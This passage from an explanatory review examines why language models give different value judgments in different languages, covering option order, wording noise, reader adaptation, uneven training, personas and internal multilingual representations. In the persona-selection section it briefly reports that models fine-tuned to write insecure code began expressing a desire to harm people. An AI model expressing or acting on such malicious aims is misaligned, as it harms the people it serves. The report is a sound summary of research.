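The figures in bits are fairer for deciding which change affects answers more, provided they are corrected for the small groups. A standard approximation puts the inflation at

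(3 − 1)(120 − 1) / (2 × 5,760 × ln 2) ≈ 0.03 bits

for order, and less than 0.002 bits for language. Subtracting these amounts puts language level with order or ahead of it for all seven models, though the lead is clear only for some, most of all the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen. The approximation assumes independent trials, which these prompts are not, so it can't settle close cases. For several of the models, translating the question and reordering its answers have about the same effect.

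Option order cannot explain why the overall pattern of answers in the survey differs between Czech and French, because every language received all 120 orders. Order effects are a greater problem for studies that use a single order. If a model prefers the first option in Arabic and the last one in English, that could look like a difference in values.

For Qwen2.5-72B, the separate effects of language, order, labels and endings add up to about 0.54 of the 0.86 bits of variation. The rest must come from interactions between these features, such as an order that changes the answer only in Czech.

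Order had a far greater effect on models without instruction training. On the first ten questions, order accounted for 0.93 bits and language for 0.015 bits in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. In the instruction-trained version, order accounted for 0.20 bits and language for 0.24. The base model may already have had differences between languages, but its answers depended so heavily on order that this test could hardly have detected them. The results therefore don't show that instruction training created those differences.

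The seven models date from 2024, and option order seems to matter less in many newer ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that putting a verdict first made models about 2 percentage points more likely to choose it. GPT-5 mini was an exception, with order effects of up to 23 points on some yes-or-no questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites evidence that reordering affects a model's written answer less than its most probable first token when the two differ. Labat and colleagues took the first token as the answer, so their results may overstate how unsteady the models would be in conversation.

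### Changes of format and differences between countries

A model's sensitivity to format is easier to judge when compared with the differences between people. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) made this comparison with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale. One question asked how important religion is in your life. In one version, 1 meant "very important" and 4 meant "not at all important", and in another the scale was reversed. The study also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of the option.

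Khan and colleagues converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Reversing the scale or changing the form of the reply often shifted a model's answers by more than that. So if a model's answers moved from the American average towards the Egyptian one when the prompt was in Arabic, the move could be smaller than the effect of reversing the scale. The experiment shows how large a language effect has to be to stand out from these format effects, but it did not vary the language, so it doesn't show whether any particular language effect is that large.

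A second experiment looked for values in the models' decisions. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs as pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The researchers then asked the five models which letters they preferred and converted their ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating had the largest effects. It shifted the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 and the preference between indulgence and restraint by 0.49, but its effect was not statistically significant for three of the six dimensions. Rating the letters separately instead of comparing them had effects of at most 0.17, and using four, five or six points on the scale had effects of at most 0.09.

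Khan and colleagues treat all of these as changes that should not affect a stable preference. That is convincing for the number of points on a scale, but less so for reasoning, since people also change their minds when they think a question through. Having the models play a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also shifted several preferences. But the hiring manager prompt described an organization "focused on improvement and progress", which could lead a model with steady values to prefer a letter with a long-term outlook. In their later experiments, even adding a neutral option changed the apparent preferences.

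### Wording and chance

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at temperature 0 the model almost always gives its most probable answer. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models 225 scenarios with two defensible choices each, and repeated every prompt many times at temperature 0. The typical model made the same choice in about 99.5% of the runs. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a higher temperature, but the variation from random sampling was still too small to explain their main findings. Their most robust differences between languages were all more than twice the standard deviation between repeated runs.

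Answers that stay the same when a prompt is repeated can still be misleading. In more than 90% of the *GYROval* scenarios where one option clearly counted as secular or as favouring personal freedom, that option came second. A model that tended to pick the second option would seem to hold those values, however often the researchers repeated the prompt.

Wording is a much larger source of variation than chance. In *Clash of Languages*, eleven models wrote about 14 political topics in 16 languages. On each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. A model with a steady position should put them in about the same place in every language.

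About 88% of the variation was between neutral passages by the same model, on the same topic and in the same language. Setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness barely changed this figure. Some of this variation is to be expected, because the ten prompts differed in more than phrasing. One might ask for a news article about the cost of renewable energy and another for a report on its infrastructure. Language and its interactions accounted for 62% of the remaining 12%, or about 7% of the total.

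The study also compared the effects of wording and language. Replacing "about" with a near-synonym such as "regarding" moved the neutral point by 0.163 units on average, after correction for sampling noise. Changing the language moved it by 0.284, about 1.7 times as much, and changing the model moved it by 0.085. Because all eleven models received the same translations, the researchers say they cannot fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of the particular words used in the translation.

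Nguyen and Ahmad suggest a simple way to judge whether a difference stands out from the noise:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture,

where σ_seed is the standard deviation when a prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt, and σ_culture is the standard deviation between models. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences the test is supposed to detect. This was so for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question. Their 30 versions also varied in tone and told the model to answer as, for instance, an average person or a world citizen. A world citizen might reasonably give different answers, so the ratio probably overstates the noise. And because it compares models in English, a study of languages would need to put the spread between languages in the denominator.

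### What a sound test needs

A sound version of the cohabitation test would use at least two independent Arabic translations, with native speakers checking each one. It would put the question in many different wordings in each language, run the scale in both directions, and keep the user's country the same. Researchers would report refusals separately for each language and check whether the scores match some of the model's written advice. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plans in advance, so they can't choose the format that gives the most striking result.

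When a study can run only a limited number of prompts, new wordings are more useful than repetitions, because a repeated prompt reproduces any bias in its wording. Most studies use too few wordings. *Clash of Languages* used ten prompts per topic in each language. That was enough to measure how answers varied by language and topic when averaged over its eleven models (reliability 0.93, where 1 is perfect), but reliability was only 0.40 for a single model on one topic in one language. A claim about how one model judges cohabitation in Arabic, for example, would need considerably more than ten prompts.

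Suppose a model scored 75 in English and 45 in Arabic, and researchers retested it with 50 wordings in each language and two Arabic translations. If the English scores all fell between 70 and 80, and the Arabic scores fell between 40 and 50 with both translations, wording, translation and chance could not explain the gap. If one Arabic translation averaged 45 and the other 70, most of the original gap would be due to the translation. If the scores ranged from 40 to 80 in both languages, with similar averages, the original two scores would be almost no evidence of a difference between English and Arabic.

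## Is the model adapting to its reader, or was it trained unevenly?

Even with careful translations and many wordings, a model might still rate cohabitation 75 in English and 45 in Arabic. The language would then be changing its answer, possibly because the model adapts to the reader it expects. Alternatively, its Arabic training text may be scarcer than its English text or express different views. Or Arabic may elicit a different persona with its own standards.

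### What each cause predicts

If the model uses Arabic as a clue to who is reading, the gap between languages should close once the user says where she grew up. When she says nothing about herself, its Arabic answers should resemble what Arabic speakers believe, or at least what its training text suggests they believe.

If uneven training causes the inconsistency, the model's answers shouldn't depend on who the reader is. Too little text in a language should make answers in that language less accurate and less consistent, while slanted text should make them lean the same way. For example, if a language's newspapers never criticize the government, answers in that language should praise the government more, even when the reader opposes it.

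A persona is a whole character, so several values should change together. An Arabic persona that disapproves of cohabitation would probably also be stricter about alcohol and divorce. The change should also depend more on the language the model reasons in than on the language of the prompt. If the model read an Arabic question but reasoned in English, its score should be closer to 75.

These causes can combine. Models learn about readers and personas from the same uneven text, so evidence for one cause doesn't rule out the others.

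### The persona selection model

The idea that a prompt can call up a persona comes from the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in detail. In this model, every training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, because it suggests what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character.

This explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple coding requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. The models did not become broadly malicious when the training prompts asked for insecure code, because following such a request doesn't suggest malice. Another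 model, trained to use archaic bird names, also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

Evidence also comes from models' internal activity, where research cited by Marks and colleagues found a direction associated with being the Assistant. The direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent human characters who resemble an assistant. Emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant end of this direction, and the model then behaves less like an assistant. Perhaps the language of a conversation can have the same effect.

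None of these experiments varied the prompt language, though. In the nearest case, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, and the model replied in German when told to answer as Pangolin. The persona determined the language there, but to explain the two cohabitation scores, the prompt language would have to determine the persona.

### Telling the model where the reader is from

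*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* tested adaptation directly, with ten dilemmas that all ended "What should I do?" In one, the user's family presses them to marry a suitable person they feel nothing for. Each dilemma came in English or in the language of the user's country, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

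The table gives the average score across Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for six of the ten countries. For comparison, English prompts that named no country averaged 4.23.

| User's country | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
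| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

The results for China and Mexico are what we would expect if the model adapts to its reader. Writing the prompt in Chinese or Spanish lowered the score by 0.2 to 0.3 points, and naming the country in an English prompt lowered it by about 0.7. Once the prompt named the country, the language it was written in made almost no difference.

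Hindi on its own had nearly the same effect as naming India. Formal Hindi may sound more deferential, but that can't explain the low score for English prompts that named India. It is less clear why Hindi was such a strong clue, since Japanese points to a single country at least as clearly but lowered the score by only 0.33.

The two scoring models knew each user's country, which could have influenced their scores, though probably not by much. Prompts for Nigerian users were in English, so the ones that named no country were the same as the American ones, and they averaged 4.17.

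The averages hide that the three models reacted differently to language, though the effects were small. When the country was named, using the local language lowered Claude's score by 0.14 points and raised Gemini's by 0.14. GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.09, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), so the study concludes that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country.

The evidence for that contrast is weak. GPT-5.4's 0.09 is not far from Gemini's 0.14, and the usual correction for running three tests would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017. Gemini's result (p = 0.034) would then no longer be significant, and Claude's (p = 0.017) would be borderline. It is safer to conclude that all three models respond more to the stated country than to the language. If a small effect of language remains, adaptation doesn't explain it, because the reader's country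 was the same in both versions.

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* found a much larger effect of language with a fixed identity. In its opening example, a model that should be answering for a British user picks Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. The study gave three open models 391 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge in eight languages. It measured agreement between the languages as

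κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is how often the answers in two languages match and P_e is how often they would match by chance. If answers matched 70% of the time and chance alone would produce 40%, κ would be 0.5.

With no stated identity, κ was 0.31 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.58 for Gemma 2 27B. With a fixed nationality, the average was only slightly higher, at 0.32, 0.42 and 0.62. If adaptation to an unknown reader had caused most of the disagreement, fixing the nationality should have removed most of it.

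However, the prompts fixed the nationality with sentences such as "You are a person from Mexico", which give the model a role to play rather than describe the reader. This distinction may matter. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared prompts about the user's country with prompts that assigned the model a persona from that country, and found that such differences in framing strongly affect how well answers match national opinion.

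The three models also played the role badly, with only 42%, 50% and 58% of their answers matching the assigned country. Gemma, the largest, scored the 58%. Some of the inconsistency is therefore a failure to do what the prompt asked, and the models that gave advice in the other study are far better at following instructions.

### Do the answers match what speakers believe?

If a model adapts well to its readers, its answers in each language should resemble the opinions of that language's speakers. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini. They used questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study that ask how justifiable an act is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For each country, they asked the questions in the languages used in the original survey and averaged ten answers.

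The answers varied considerably with the language but did not reproduce the differences between populations. They matched national opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model often gave similar answers for Western and non-Western countries whose people disagree with each other.

The pattern also depended on the subject. In every language, the model condemned bribery and tax evasion more strongly than most people do. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, its answers stayed close to the range found in Western countries. On political violence, the model's answers differed more between countries than people's answers did. Adaptation can't easily explain that last result, because people's opinions didn't vary as much.

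A model's answers in Arabic could move towards Egyptian opinion and still end up far from it, so a poor match doesn't prove that the model isn't adapting. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) compared how the prompt's language and a stated cultural perspective affected ten models' answers to 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Both could move answers towards the values of the matching country, but stating the perspective improved the match more. Using both together was no better than stating the perspective in English. We would expect this if the models were adapting, because the language should add nothing once a model has been told whose perspective to take. But neither method overcame the models' bias towards values associated with the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

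Perhaps a prompt's language is a weak clue to its cultural context. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answered questions about a culture better when an English prompt stated the cultural context than when the prompt was only in the local language. So the models had relevant knowledge that they did not use. Adding a single culturally relevant word to the local-language prompt greatly reduced the gap.

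A model may also adapt to a stereotype. In *When AI Speaks*, Japan ranks as the most individualist of the ten countries in the survey data. But English prompts containing "I am from Japan" got advice with the same average score as prompts that named China or Mexico. The study attributes this to an outdated picture of Japan in the training text.

The ranking is more informative than the study's headline figure, a gap of 0.76 points between the advice and local opinion, with the advice more individualist. To calculate this gap, the study converted survey answers to the same 1-to-5 scale. Japan's attitude to divorce came out as 5.00, which a true national average could reach only if every respondent gave the most extreme answer. The size of the gap is therefore hard to interpret.

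If the model may be adapting to a stereotype of its readers, adaptation is harder to refute, because a mismatch with their real opinions no longer counts against it. A fairer test would ask the model what people in Japan believe, then check whether its advice to a Japanese user moves towards that answer.

### The amount and content of the training text

*One Model, Many Morals* compared 13 open models with native speakers of six languages, who had judged moral dilemmas in their own language. It scored agreement using F1, which is 1 when all of a model's judgments match the speakers'. If the models adapted equally well to each group of speakers, the scores should be similar, but they were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

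The Hindi score is so low that it probably doesn't reflect different values. On a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer, a model that said yes every time would score 0.33. The models may have judged badly in Hindi, which favours uneven training as the explanation. The amount of training text can't be the only factor, though, because Russian scored highest (0.51) on a set of dilemmas judged by Chinese annotators, slightly ahead of English, Chinese and Spanish.

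Agreement between languages shows a similar pattern. In the study of fixed nationalities, κ for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.46 among English, Chinese and Spanish, which have plenty of text online, and 0.27 among Indonesian, Persian, Korean, Arabic and Greek. The gap was smaller for Gemma (0.63 and 0.57). The researchers note that these groups also differ in script, region and translation quality, so they don't claim that scarce text causes the disagreement.

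Two models with a common origin provide better evidence about training. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five models 20 questions, without cultural cues, on subjects such as health and business. Another model consistently graded the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. But Sarvam-m, which its developer tuned for Indian users, was relatively good in Hindi, while Magistral was relatively good in Chinese and Portuguese. Both began as the same Mistral model, so the difference must come from their later training.

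The answers also differed in content. Even after Jain and Chopra translated them all into English, the grading model could usually assign each one to the culture of its original language. A user who asks for business advice in Hindi may therefore get advice that is more Indian and less useful. Adaptation to the reader might explain the Indian content but not the lower usefulness.

Models with better language skills don't always match local values more closely. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, without saying where the people lived. They then compared the imagined opinions with real survey data. In Google's Gemma family, models that were better at a language matched its speakers' opinions more closely. Among three older OpenAI models, this held only for English, and the models that were better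 at Dutch matched its speakers' opinions less closely.

The researchers chose Danish and Dutch because each belongs mainly to one country. Danish prompts should produce Danish opinions if a model's opinions come from pretraining text, and American opinions if they come from post-training, which is mostly in English. Of the six models, five were closer to American than to local opinion in Dutch, three in Danish, and none in Portuguese.

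The clearest evidence that content matters concerns politics. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that governments already influence models' answers through the training data. One of their six studies covered 38 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. They asked GPT-5.5 about each country's politics in that language and in English. They report in Good Authority, a politics website, that the less open a country's media were, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable to those in power than the English answer.

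That comparison alone doesn't rule out adaptation, since a model might describe the government favorably because it predicts that a Vietnamese reader supports the government. The comparison is correlational, so Waight and colleagues also looked for state-coordinated media in open training data and ran pretraining experiments. Given that additional evidence, uneven training data is the best explanation for these political answers.

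*One Model, Many Morals* tried to trace the moral reasoning of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, back to its sources. Only about 3% of the words in the model's English answers belonged to passages copied exactly from that data, so the model was not reciting its training text. The matching passages were mostly in the same language as the answer. For Chinese answers, about 89% of the matching passages with a web address came from Chinese pages.

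Although these sources differed, the paper reports that the reasoning was similar. In five of the six languages, the explanations relied most on utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, while in Hindi they relied most on duties. The paper concludes that similar reasoning can develop from different texts. But the explanations came from another model, Qwen3.5-27B, so no single model showed both the different sources and the similar reasoning. Matching passages also can't show that a text caused an answer.

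### The language of reasoning

When a user writes in Chinese, the model usually reads and reasons in Chinese, so an ordinary test can't separate the effects of the input language from those of the reasoning language. Li, Kang and De Bie separated them in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) by also having models reason about English stories in Chinese and Chinese stories in English. They used 847 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese dataset. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

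Nine models judged the stories in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of guilty verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the story's language shifted it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were 6.9 and 3.3. Most models were more lenient in Chinese.

The persona explanation predicts that the reasoning language will have the larger effect, as it did. But changing the story's language overturned about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language, and on the Chinese dilemmas it overturned more for seven of the nine models. If ten verdicts change from guilty to innocent and ten change the other way, the share of guilty verdicts stays the same. So changing the reasoning language must have moved verdicts more consistently in one direction than changing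 the story's language did.

To make the models reason in Chinese, the researchers used instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". That assigns a persona as well as a language, so the experiment can't show which one caused the effect. When the researchers told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. The length of the reasoning may also matter, because the Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning.

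Li and colleagues then examined whether the models' priorities changed. They scored each story for moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, and fitted the equation

log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ β_d x_d,

where p is the probability of a guilty verdict, x_d is the story's score for concern d, and β_d is the effect of that concern on the verdict. The constant β₀ is the model's general severity. The language changed β₀ much more than it changed the order of the β_d. Rankings of the concerns were similar across the four combinations, with an average correlation of 0.88.

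The models therefore ranked the concerns similarly in both languages, but were less ready to condemn in one of them. This suggests a single set of priorities with a changeable threshold, and counts against a persona with different values. The measure is coarse, however, because there were only seven concerns to rank.

The persona explanation also doesn't easily account for values that should change together but don't. In the informal test of March 2026, Arabic prompts lowered scores for premarital sex and homosexuality, but scores for gender equality were comparatively stable. A persona modelled on a conservative writer would probably be less favourable to all three. Some changes that do occur together may also be only changes in manner, such as the warmth and encouragement that tended to appear together in Anthropic's study of Claude's conversations.

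The language a model reasons in affects some models' verdicts much more than others'. Changing it moved the share of guilty verdicts by more than 20 points for the Chinese model Ernie and by less than 3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to. So for some models, changing the prompt language may not change the reasoning language, as Piper found with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

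### Why no single cause is enough

Uneven training can't be the whole explanation, because the words "I am from India" changed the advice in English, where training text is most plentiful. The models must also have been responding to information about the user. But adaptation to the user doesn't explain poor judgment in Hindi, or why verdicts change when only the reasoning language changes. A separate persona for each language would explain the effect of reasoning language better than it would explain the stable order of priorities.

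The causes probably act at different stages. Pretraining text links Hindi with India and India with certain attitudes, and it contains more of some languages than others. Post-training then affects how strongly a model acts on these links, which could be why Sarvam-m and Magistral differ despite their common origin. The prompt provides clues about the reader, and a stated country is usually a stronger clue than the language. If so, two models could give opposite answers to the same Arabic question, and both answers could come from uneven training as well as adaptation.

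### When should a model adapt?

Some questions have different correct answers in different places. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests models on such questions, including ones about tax dates and mains voltage. Someone who asks in Danish when taxes are due almost certainly wants the Danish date, so giving the American one would be a mistake. A question in Spanish could come from many countries, so a model would do better to ask which one.

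Advice about cohabitation also depends partly on facts. A couple may face objections from relatives or landlords in one country and none in another, and a good adviser would mention those objections. This is a reason to change the practical advice, but a weaker reason to change a score for how good cohabitation is for society, unless the question is about that particular society.

Vicario and colleagues distinguish questions with verifiable answers, where consistency is desirable, from moral questions whose answers depend on culture. On moral questions, identical answers in every language could mean that a model is reliable or that it is imposing one culture's values on everyone. Comparing the answers with survey data can't settle whether identical or varying answers are better, because a view held by most people in a country isn't necessarily good advice for a particular user.

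Adapting to language alone is risky, even when some adaptation would help. An Arabic speaker may have grown up in Stockholm, and a Hindi speaker may disagree with most of her neighbours. Naming the culture is also risky, since *Localized Cultural Knowledge* found that it made answers more uniform and more stereotyped. What users say about themselves is the best information, and a model that ignores it because of the prompt language is making a mistake.

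Some differences between languages are faults regardless of what the reader wants. No reader benefits from worse health advice in Swahili. If a model describes a government more favorably in that government's own language than in English, the people who live under it get less reliable information than foreigners who read about it in English. Users would struggle to notice either difference because most see only one version.

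Training for consistency can reduce such differences, but it has drawbacks. The researchers who studied fixed nationalities asked each model the same question in eight languages and trained it to prefer the most common answer. This raised κ by 0.07 to 0.10 but reduced the share of Llama's answers that matched an assigned nationality from 50% to 43%. A gentler version of the method recovered most of that loss. The researchers warn that the method could impose one culture's answers on every language, and recommend using it only when the prompt states whose culture applies.

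## Do different languages share the same concepts and values inside the model?

When the hypothetical model scores cohabitation 75 in English and 45 in Arabic, both prompts might activate the same concept of cohabitation, to which the model applies a different standard in each language. Or each language might activate its own concept, with its own associations. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone, so they examine the network's activity between the prompt and the answer, and alter it to see how the answer changes.

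### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text in layers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer adjusts. The largest Llama 2 model has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers per token, so each list is a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. After the last layer, the model compares the list with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary and gives closer matches a higher probability of being the next token.

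An internal representation is a pattern in these numbers that stands for something, such as a flower or harmfulness. It often takes the form of a direction: the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the concept. The usual measure of how alike two directions a and b are is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions would almost always score between −0.04 and 0.04. Real networks use some directions much more than others, so even unrelated concepts can score above this range.

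### Reading the middle layers as words

English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's pretraining text, so the model might handle a French question by translating it into English, working out the answer and translating that back. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of this with a technique called the logit lens. A model normally converts its internal activations into next-token probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would have predicted had it stopped there.

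Each prompt had one obvious next word. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" with a blank for the answer, 花 ("flower"). In the 80-layer model, the first 40 layers gave no word much probability. From layer 41 to layer 70, English words such as "flower" were more probable than the Chinese answers, although nothing in the prompt was in English. The Chinese words overtook them only in the last ten layers. A fill-in-the-blank task gave a similar pattern. But when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of that word rose at least as early as that of its English translation.

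Wendler and colleagues propose that the model works with concepts that are distinct from English words but lie closer to them than to words in other languages, because it was trained on so much English. This is a more cautious interpretation than translation through English, which is what the result looks like. In the middle layers, much of the activity pointed in directions that have little to do with any word, and the logit lens can't detect that part.

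The logit lens only observes, though. To find out whether a model uses such concepts, researchers have to change them.

### Swapping one concept for another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching. They ran a model on two prompts, copied some of its activity from one run into the other, and checked how the answer changed. For example, one prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the other asked it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activity at the end of the German-to-Italian prompt into the same place in the French-to-Chinese prompt, one layer at a time.

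Doing this in the first dozen layers did not change the model's output, the Chinese word for "lemon". Doing it in layers 12 to 16 produced "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and doing it from layer 17 on produced "libro", the Italian for "book". The model had therefore determined the output language before the concept, and the language could change while the concept stayed the same.

Two explanations were still possible. The model might have one concept of a book, separate from any language. Or it might have a German book-concept, a Dutch one and so on, with a separate route for translating between each pair of languages. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept over several languages. Suppose the activity for a concept C in language i is the sum of a concept part and a language part:

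h_i = z_C + z_i.

The average over k languages is then

z_C + (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / k.

Averaging the representations across languages leaves the concept part intact and blurs the language parts together. If concept and language were inseparable, the model couldn't translate the average.

The researchers averaged the activity for "book" over five prompts with different language pairs and used it to replace the activity for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model produced the Chinese word for "book", and gave it a higher probability than when the activity came from a single pair. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not raise the probability in this way, so the improvement came from mixing languages. The result held for several other models, including Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23. Llama 2 could also define the averaged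 concept about as well as the ordinary word.

These were very simple concepts, many of which one could draw. Dumas and colleagues didn't test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. "Cohabitation" is probably harder to translate than "lemon" but easier than "Waldeinsamkeit". Every language can describe it, but the usual words may have different legal and religious associations.

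### Is the shared space neutral or English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the shared space is centred on English. They had four models write sentences in several languages and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of the words from Gemma 2 27B, 69% from Mixtral 8x22B, 55% from Llama 3.1 70B and 41% from Aya 23 35B. Of the four, Aya was trained on the most languages, while Gemma was trained mainly on English. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya this was much less common for grammatical words such as "and".

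Schut and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activity to strengthen or weaken a concept. They worked out a direction for a topic, such as animals, from sentences in one language and added it while the model wrote in another. English directions generally worked best, even when the output was in French or Dutch. They argue that directions from every language would work about equally well if the model's concept space were truly universal.

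That conclusion doesn't quite follow. A model trained on far more English may represent animals more precisely in English, so an English sample could give the best estimate of a neutral concept. A fairer test would compare the English direction with an average over several other languages.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, made a similar comparison by patching. In a translation prompt, they replaced the model's activity for one noun with its activity for another, taken either from an English copying task or from an average over language pairs without English. For English output, the activity from the English task worked best at first, with the average close behind. For Chinese and Russian output, the average worked as well or better. This suggests that English isn't always the best route to a concept. Their model, EuroLLM-1.7B, was trained on text that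 was about 50% English for most of training, compared with nearly 90% for Llama 2, so how strongly the shared space leans toward English may depend on the mix of languages in the training text.

Körner and colleagues mainly wanted to find out when the shared space forms, so they tested 26 saved versions of EuroLLM from successive points in pretraining. If a model started with separate concepts for each language and gradually merged them, averaged concepts should fail early in training and work later. For most language pairs, averaged concepts worked at least as well as ordinary translation from early on. The gains were smaller when the output was in Russian, which had less training data than English or Chinese.

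Translation into and out of languages such as Estonian and Finnish improved in the last tenth of training. The researchers suggest this came from new data in which the same text appeared in many languages, rather than mostly in English and one other language. But the developers also increased the share of high-quality text at that point, so either change could be responsible.

Native speakers found that averaging doesn't always improve a model's translations. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The unaltered model chose "avocado", while the averaged concept led it to "attorney", the answer the researchers had expected. With the Spanish "mañana", averaging changed "morning" to "tomorrow", although both are correct. Averaging keeps the meaning that languages share and removes what is specific to one of them.

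That limits what we can learn about values from these experiments. Suppose the model associates the Arabic phrase for living together before marriage with sin, but not the English one. Averaging over many languages would weaken that association, and the model could still translate the phrase perfectly. Successful patching shows that languages share a core concept, but each language may add associations that affect the model's judgment.

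### Value directions in 16 languages

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, were the first to extend this kind of work from English to value concepts in many languages. They studied fairness, truthfulness, toxicity, harmfulness, commonsense morality, deontology (judging acts by duties) and utilitarianism. For each value, they collected pairs of texts that differed in that respect, such as a request for a tutorial on making breakfast and one on making a bomb. The direction for the value was the average difference in the model's activity:

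v = (1/N) Σ (r⁺ − r⁻),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the activity for the two texts in a pair and N is the number of pairs. They then checked whether this direction put new pairs in the right order. Guessing would succeed half the time.

The test used 16 languages and three families of models. Even the smallest model was right at least 65% of the time in every language it had seen in pretraining, and BLOOMZ-7B1 exceeded 81% in 10 of its 12 pretraining languages. The directions were most similar across languages in the middle layers, as expected if those layers hold the shared concepts.

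How similar the directions were across languages depended on the training data. In Llama 2, the directions for the other languages resembled one another but differed from the English ones. In BLOOMZ, where English made up only 30% of the data, the outliers were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, each with 0.5% or less. Directions from languages with plenty of data often worked better in a language with little data than its own directions did, and the reverse was less common. The same connection with data volume appears in newer models.

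A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones shows that the model can tell them apart, but not which it favours. The texts were also machine-translated from English and kept their original labels, so the test couldn't detect cases where speakers of different languages disagree about which acts are harmful or unfair.

### Chinese values in other languages

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what models favour, because the models had to choose between actions. Its dataset, C-Voices, covers the twelve values that China's government promotes as core socialist values, including harmony, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote dilemmas on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*. In each, one option upholds a value and the other gives it up for short-term or personal gain. Two annotators cut the 19,200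 Chinese dilemmas to 14,400, and the researchers had these translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, for a total of 86,400.

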